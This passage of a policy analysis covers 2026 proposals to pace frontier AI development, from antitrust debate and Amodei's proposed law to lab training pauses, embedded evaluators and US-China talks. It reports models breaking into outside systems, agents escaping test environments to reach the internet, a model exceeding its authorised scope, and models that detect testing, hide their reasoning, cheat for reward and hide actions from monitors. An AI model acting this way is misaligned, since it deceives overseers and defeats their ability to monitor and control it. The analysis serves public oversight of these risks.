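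In September, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

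Antitrust officials were sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

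In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. According to an article on Mondaq, this does not necessarily settle whether companies can make agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Two labs that agree not to train a model past a log-perplexity of 0.70 are limiting how good their products can be, whereas labs that warn each other about a security flaw are still competing.

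Lawyers disagree about how courts should treat such an agreement. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the labs have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists look first at whether output falls, not at the motive. He thinks the labs could have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition, and that the law would then also protect the restrictions needed to make it work.

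Both sides can cite the European Commission's decision to fine carmakers about a billion dollars. The carmakers had cooperated on reducing emissions and agreed not to do better than the law required. Labs would be restraining themselves for safety, whereas the carmakers held back cleaner technology, but in both cases rivals agree not to outdo one another.

New guidelines from the agencies could reduce the uncertainty. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when the newsletter aicentral published *The “Safety” Cartel* in the summer of 2026. But guidelines would not prevent private lawsuits. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development,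 potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which a panel of contributors was asked whether pacing needs special protection.

Labs would avoid much of this difficulty if Congress set the limits.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei proposed such a law on 30 November. It would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

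1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, under an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it may help develop its successors.
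5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds, which companies may pass only with corresponding improvements in safety.

Amodei would let states adopt stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the law. He gave no values for the thresholds.

The power to block is the strongest of the five, because it covers models a lab keeps for its own research as well as those it sells. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes it as a power to halt development temporarily. The regulator would rely on the tests and the company's own risk assessments. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

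Its main weakness is that nobody can yet measure the risk reliably. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports the power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable. He would still trust the government more than companies weighing the risks and benefits of their own work. The tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

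A company could also comply only on paper. Zvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them tightly enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and he regards only the Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development than let them proceed if they can show enough safety. An inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether safety has kept up with capability. But labs would find ways to get more research out of the same chips, so regulators might have to keep lowering the cap.

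### The waiting period

The compulsory wait requires less judgement because compliance depends mostly on how much time has passed. During the wait, a lab could still use the new model for safety work and its older models for other research, so development would slow but not stop. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

A fixed wait has more effect as progress gets faster. Waiting 75 days is a modest delay for a lab that produces a much better model once a year, but it would largely determine the pace of a lab that could otherwise produce one every month. A fixed wait is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a sudden acceleration, even for people who think the present pace is acceptable.

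Inspectors would have to know which model did which work inside a company. Embedded evaluators with access to usage records could probably find out. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves a loophole, because a company might make many small upgrades, none large enough to trigger the rule. The exemption for safety work also needs a boundary, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it better at research too.

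The AI Futures Project modeled the wait as beginning in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement, an assumption that Lifland calls generous. In the model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are highly uncertain. Lifland thinks the idea is promising but wants a longer wait than Amodei does, and much longer than the 14 days that Anthropic is trying on its own.

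### Whether a slowdown without China is enough

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei does not say so explicitly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September Amodei had also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

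Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. They doubt that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time they think is needed, so they conclude that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

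They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down. The plan's obvious drawback is that the United States might lose most of its lead if the talks took six months and failed.

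The disagreement depends largely on how long the safety work will take. Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment. But he puts American labs' lead at six to twelve months, and two years is at least twice that. He hopes to protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better defences against the theft of models.

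Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about an American pause, which they estimated in 2025 would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Zvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. If Amodei would still oppose one, his objection is not mainly about China.

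If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, the 60-to-90-day wait would use up only about two months of the lead before AI research was fully automated. The United States could accept that without China's agreement, but Lifland wants a slowdown lasting years. That would need China's participation, and probably inspections like those in MIRI's draft treaty, since neither government would trust the other to comply.

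## What AI companies did after the letter

Between August and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. They did this without a joint agreement, although proposals for a joint slowdown assume that a company loses by slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* had asked the government for tools and made no request of the companies, so these steps neither met nor refused what it asked for. They give some idea of how far a lab will slow down without an agreement, and why.

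| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning | Tighter security after the July break-ins |
| 28 August | OpenAI let its largest planned reinforcement learning run go ahead after holding it back | Tighter security after the July break-ins |
| 31 August | Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Better alignment and security |
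| 20 September | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | A model had reached the internet |
| 28 September | News broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its authorised scope in tests |
| 16 November | OpenAI named four embedded assessors | Public reporting on risks, and a White House accord |
| 30 November | Amodei described a pretraining delay of at least six weeks and a trial 14-day rule | A higher standard of safety for the next models |

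### OpenAI's pauses

Two days after the letter came out, Axios reported that Altman had said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. He called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". The pause is very unlikely to have been a response to the letter, since he was already describing it by then.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. This is presumably the training that prepares a model for use in products. It is unclear whether this was the pause Altman had referred to in July. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI began to release its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, six days after that run went ahead, so the pauses did not delay the release for long.

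OpenAI's September pause is better documented. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their closed test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October.

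OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, and outsiders had only the company's word for when the pause ended. The company also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. It said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

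On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol instead. Zvi wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capability index and was three points behind it on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

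If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision delayed OpenAI by a month or two, and the company kept its position near the top. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in that time, but nobody outside the company can compare the two models to check, because GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale.

### Anthropic's summer and the September essay

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Like the clause OpenAI adopted in 2025, the change made Anthropic's caution depend on what its rivals do. It also means that no published rule required Anthropic to act as it did later that year.

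According to Anadolu Agency (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Such environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Readers of the announcement could not confirm the pause, though METR, which was working inside the company at the time, perhaps could have.

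On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the July letter, which he had signed. The Indian Express reports that he took a harder position because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

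Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Altman said he agreed with Amodei and that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Those discussions probably included some of the 330 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter on its first day, as well as people who had spent August dealing with the break-in.

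The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Musk's lab) all endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. But the newspaper objected that Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time, mainly by tightening controls on chips.

The newspaper tested this with a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to expect a greater loss from a catastrophe, but a shortage of chips doesn't stop it. That would be a reason to give Beijing evidence about incidents. By the newspaper's count, Amodei spent one sentence on this and three paragraphs on chips. But a model with four parameters can't settle the matter, because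 a laggard with too few chips may be unable to sprint even if it wants to.

The newspaper also doubted that anyone could enforce a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Amodei compared such a limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, but satellites can count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions, which is a strong argument for having someone inside.

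### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

The evaluation group Apollo Research argued for access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often received a model only once it was finished, shortly before its public release. The Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running, and a tester cannot learn that from the model. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work itself, but that does not undermine its point about timing.

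Labs had begun to admit evaluators before Amodei made his promise, and OpenAI had done so before the July letter. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

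METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October.

Outside researchers also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and their experience shows how much such work depends on having enough time. Three people, two of them from METR, first got two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. METR's stay at Anthropic lasted about 11 weeks and produced a much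 more thorough report. It began on 12 August, a month before Amodei publicly promised such access.

He promised "employee-like" access, and Altman matched that promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four organisations to work under its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their own announcements, Mother Jones and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the main terms.

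| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control | OpenAI can withhold information and approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
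| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal |

Transluce has explained its terms in the most detail. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it writes that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access, and can redact intellectual property and other non-public information from the report.

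Transluce takes no payment, controls what it writes and will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted report. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal models, since one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype. If Transluce found the same kind of fault in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

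In at least one respect, Apollo has better terms than the evaluators had in the summer. It is sending six people for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Readers can therefore judge how far to trust the findings, even where they can't see all the evidence.

Several researchers complained that the programme fell far short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has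 to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is unlikely to reassure someone with a complaint about management.

Tomek Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. He had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the break-in, and was one of three safety employees it had recently fired. He may hold a grudge, but his job gave him direct knowledge of how the company treats evaluators.

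OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce does plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Reuters reported that companies also worry that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals. This worry is a reason for some of the restrictions, such as the company devices, but not for limiting which colleagues may discuss safety.

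In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Saying that nobody forced OpenAI slightly understates the pressure it was under. The company itself tied the programme to the White House accord on AI, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September, and California sued it over its safety record at about the time of the announcement.

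Zvi thinks the labs in general, including Anthropic, have failed to give the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Amodei still lists giving evaluators employee-like access among the practices Anthropic has adopted. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic, but the company's redactions kept much of it from the public.

### The six-week delay

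On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part of his essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage that drew the most attention, in which he wrote that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

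Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic stopped only pretraining. It could still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning and use them in its research.

The newsletter Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original date in November and won't see when pretraining starts in January, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that the announcement could be true but mean little, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and would then have spent the next weeks' computing power on their later training anyway.

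The best evidence that Anthropic really delayed training a model is the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches reports that the company told investors in the prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to guard against theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Even Tech Trenches believes the delay happened, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before the essay, so it did not invent the delay to accompany a call for legislation.

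Still, the legal risk is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because investors usually sue when a company has hidden bad news and they have lost money. If Anthropic had secretly started training on time, its shareholders would have owned a company that was further ahead than they thought, and few would have sued. Expressions like "recently" and "more than a month" are also vague. And no statement about a date can answer Archimedes's question of what Anthropic would otherwise have done with its computers.

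An embedded evaluator could answer it by comparing the original training plan with records of how the company used its chips. METR had access to Anthropic's records of training compute but left on 29 October, before the original start date, so someone else would have to check in January.

The six-week delay to pretraining may set Anthropic back more than a comparison with its earlier, longer delay suggests. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Tech Trenches asks why Anthropic published only a defensive post about the four-month delay but a legislative programme with the six-week one. One answer is that a company that delays a release can still use the model for its own research, whereas a company that delays pretraining has no new model to use. Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic's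 shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay was published, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

Anthropic took other steps whose effect is harder to estimate. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. If the researchers stay in their new jobs, that could slow progress for longer than a six-week delay would.

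### The 14-day rule

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The rule is a small-scale trial of the waiting period he wants Congress to impose on every frontier lab.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work, and that Amodei does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. The newsletter's author compares the rule to the file of instructions he gives his coding agents, one of which twice did something the file forbade in capital letters.

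Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, and Anthropic's monitoring records should show which model did which work. Until the company shares those records with somebody, the public has to trust it. In the essay, Amodei argued for a law by warning against relying entirely on big technology companies to regulate themselves, and that warning applies to his own experiment too.

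Even if labs follow a 14-day waiting period, legislators may not learn much from it about a longer one, because a lab can fill two weeks with safety tests it would have run anyway. Difficult cases will arise when the waiting period is long enough that researchers want a way around it.

### The releases that continued

Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Tech Trenches concludes that the products that earned money arrived on schedule and that only a training run nobody could see was delayed.

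That is a fair description, but releases lag behind development. A lab starts pretraining a model long before selling it, so a delay in November 2026 would affect releases in 2027. The autumn releases show only that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was willing to hold back most of what it had already built.

Google did not announce a pause, although Logan Kilpatrick, who works there, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". According to Zvi, the last of Google's four Gemini 4 models, Neon, scored within one point of GPT-6.2 Astra and four points of Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index. The three companies are so close that any of them could lose its place by pausing for a few months.

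xAI is not known to have slowed anything either, despite Musk's endorsement of the essay. At Meta, Zuckerberg said in September that his company had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The two statements are consistent with his view that labs can police themselves, and the delay concerned a product launch, so it does not show whether Meta would hold back its research.

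### What staff said in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that recent models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders expected researchers to find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

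Mills describes two technical problems behind the worry. In reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. The newest models also write down less of their reasoning, which monitors check for signs of cheating. Sources said some models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version to satisfy the people checking it.

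One proposal under debate was to keep future frontier models inside the companies, which would make it harder for criminals to misuse them. But this would not stop a model from escaping its test environment or helping to build a successor, and outsiders would know even less about what the labs had. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company. Citing the pretraining delay, the spokesperson added that Anthropic might accept the cost of slowing down. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and neither company's statement contradicted the claim that staff were worried.

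The report is difficult to weigh because its sources are anonymous. The "more than two dozen" sources included people from outside the companies, and readers can't tell how many had used the models they described or how senior they were. Even if all of them had been employees, they would have been about 0.2% of the two companies' combined staff, based on LinkedIn's figures. Worried people are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter, particularly when they fear, as some of these sources did, that executives will put profits before safety.

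Some of what the November sources said has support from people who gave their names. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company had doubts about at least one model. Hundreds of people signed the cautious July letter, while the November sources made much stronger claims anonymously. This roughly fits the tradeoff Zvi described between how explicit a letter is and how many people will sign it.

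A resignation can put a name to a strong claim, but it has a greater drawback, because the company loses an employee who might have objected from inside. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly before Amodei's September essay and announced it on social media. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits him with making safety concerns mainstream. In November Coxon pledged to donate his equity, which makes it hard to accuse him of protecting an investment.

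### Incidents or signatures

Neither company named the letter among its reported reasons for these steps. The letter may still have influenced them, since few executives like to say that their staff pushed them into something. But the security incidents better explain OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped training after the July break-in and again when a model reached the internet in September, and it ended the second pause on 1 October, once it had repaired its defences. Pressure from a letter with more than 300 signatures would have continued after the company fixed a configuration error.

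The public also learned much more about the July break-in after the letter appeared, so the letter's influence is easy to confuse with that of the break-in. OpenAI discovered only after the attack that its models had had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training. Zvi wrote in August that a lot of people had become far more alarmed as such details came out. An executive who took a harder line in September than in July could have been reacting to these details.

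Anthropic's pretraining delay fits this explanation less well, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. Incidents may still have shaped the "higher standard" he wanted the next model to meet, since he had cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for his September essay. The letter is unlikely to have persuaded him that pacing was needed, because he signed it. It might have reassured him that his staff would accept a delay, but since more than 500 of them signed, he probably knew that already.

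Staff opinion can also influence a lab without a letter. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, who quotes the passage, suspects that some applicants name such practices mainly to please Anthropic, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much those practices matter.

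If Amodei is right about recruiting, the July 2026 list showed every lab that hundreds of the people it most wanted to hire or keep cared about being able to slow down. Competition for those people could explain why OpenAI quickly decided to match Anthropic's promise on evaluators, but so could the fact that OpenAI's agents had just broken into someone else's computers. The two motives may have strengthened each other, because the break-in gave OpenAI more reason than usual to worry about what its own researchers thought of it.

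## What governments did with the request

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By 2 December 2026 the Trump administration had opened talks with China about AI risks and obtained voluntary promises from six companies, while members of Congress had proposed several bills. No government is known to have started or funded work on pacing tools in response to the letter.

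Unlike pacing tools, other safeguards such as outside audits can make a lab's work safer without affecting its speed. Talks between governments provide neither pacing tools nor other safeguards by themselves, but they could meet part of the request as a first step in an international effort.

### The White House in September

The White House is not known to have answered the letter directly. Four days before the letter came out, Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the Hugging Face incident, one of the events behind the letter. The Commerce Department had also used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Those controls limited who could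 use finished models but did not limit how fast labs built new ones.

In September, Trump commented on a slowdown in response to Amodei's essay and the other chief executives who endorsed it. When reporters in Ireland asked him about it on 13 September, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way (Ruwitch, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, 2026). The next day he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). In another post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies (Hindustan Times, *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*). On 26 September he said the United States was "not going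 to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Trump refused to slow AI development, although the employees had not asked him to slow it. But a president who considers the danger a hoax has little reason to fund preparations against it. His concern about China conflicts less with the letter, since a joint slowdown that both countries could verify would let the United States keep its lead.

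Vice President JD Vance said the companies' pleas for regulation looked like "a bit of a trojan horse". He also argued that the companies could already prevent bad outcomes, saying "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Sinofsky had made the same objection to the letter.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police", and press accounts describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

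The accord is a related safeguard, but none of its reported commitments concerns the speed of development. A company could have excellent internal controls, pass its audit and still double the pace of its research. The accord has had at least one practical effect, since OpenAI cited it when admitting embedded assessors in November.

An auditor could also help enforce a limit on the pace of AI development if governments later set one. The auditor would need access to the models a company keeps for its own research and an obligation to report violations to someone outside the company. A voluntary accord gives a company that is breaking the limit no reason to accept either condition.

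The membership is also too narrow. It includes xAI, which was not among the July signatories, and Nvidia, whose chips the labs depend on, but no Chinese developer. A pace that bound only these companies would face Trump's own objection about China.

### The dialogue with China

The accord came four days after Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to keep talking about AI. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had already held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

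ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the summit agreement, which match closely. Officials would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and China "in" November. The White House called the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump claimed that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", whereas Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

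Neither account mentions the pace of AI development. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent suggested that the talks might cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Those are some of the dangers the signers wanted time to address. But two governments can warn each other about such agents without either knowing how quickly the other's labs are building more capable ones.

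The incident channel is a more concrete safeguard than the dialogue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it would probably cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The China specialist Paul Triolo expected either government to alert the other if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. The United States would need new rules to require such reports, so the channel's usefulness depends partly on US domestic policy.

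Running such a channel might still teach officials something they would need for pacing, because they would have to agree on a threshold, decide what evidence to share and protect secrets while sharing it. But an alert goes out after something has gone wrong, while enforcing a pace would require each side to learn about the other's training or research as it happened. That information is far more sensitive. By mid-November, little had been settled in public even about the alert channel, which is the simpler task. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

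UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri, still described it as scheduled for that month. The essay proposed that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. By 2 December neither government was known to have announced that the meeting had taken place. They may have postponed it or met without publicity, and an unreported meeting could have produced something useful, but no result is public so far.

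### "Joint guardrails"

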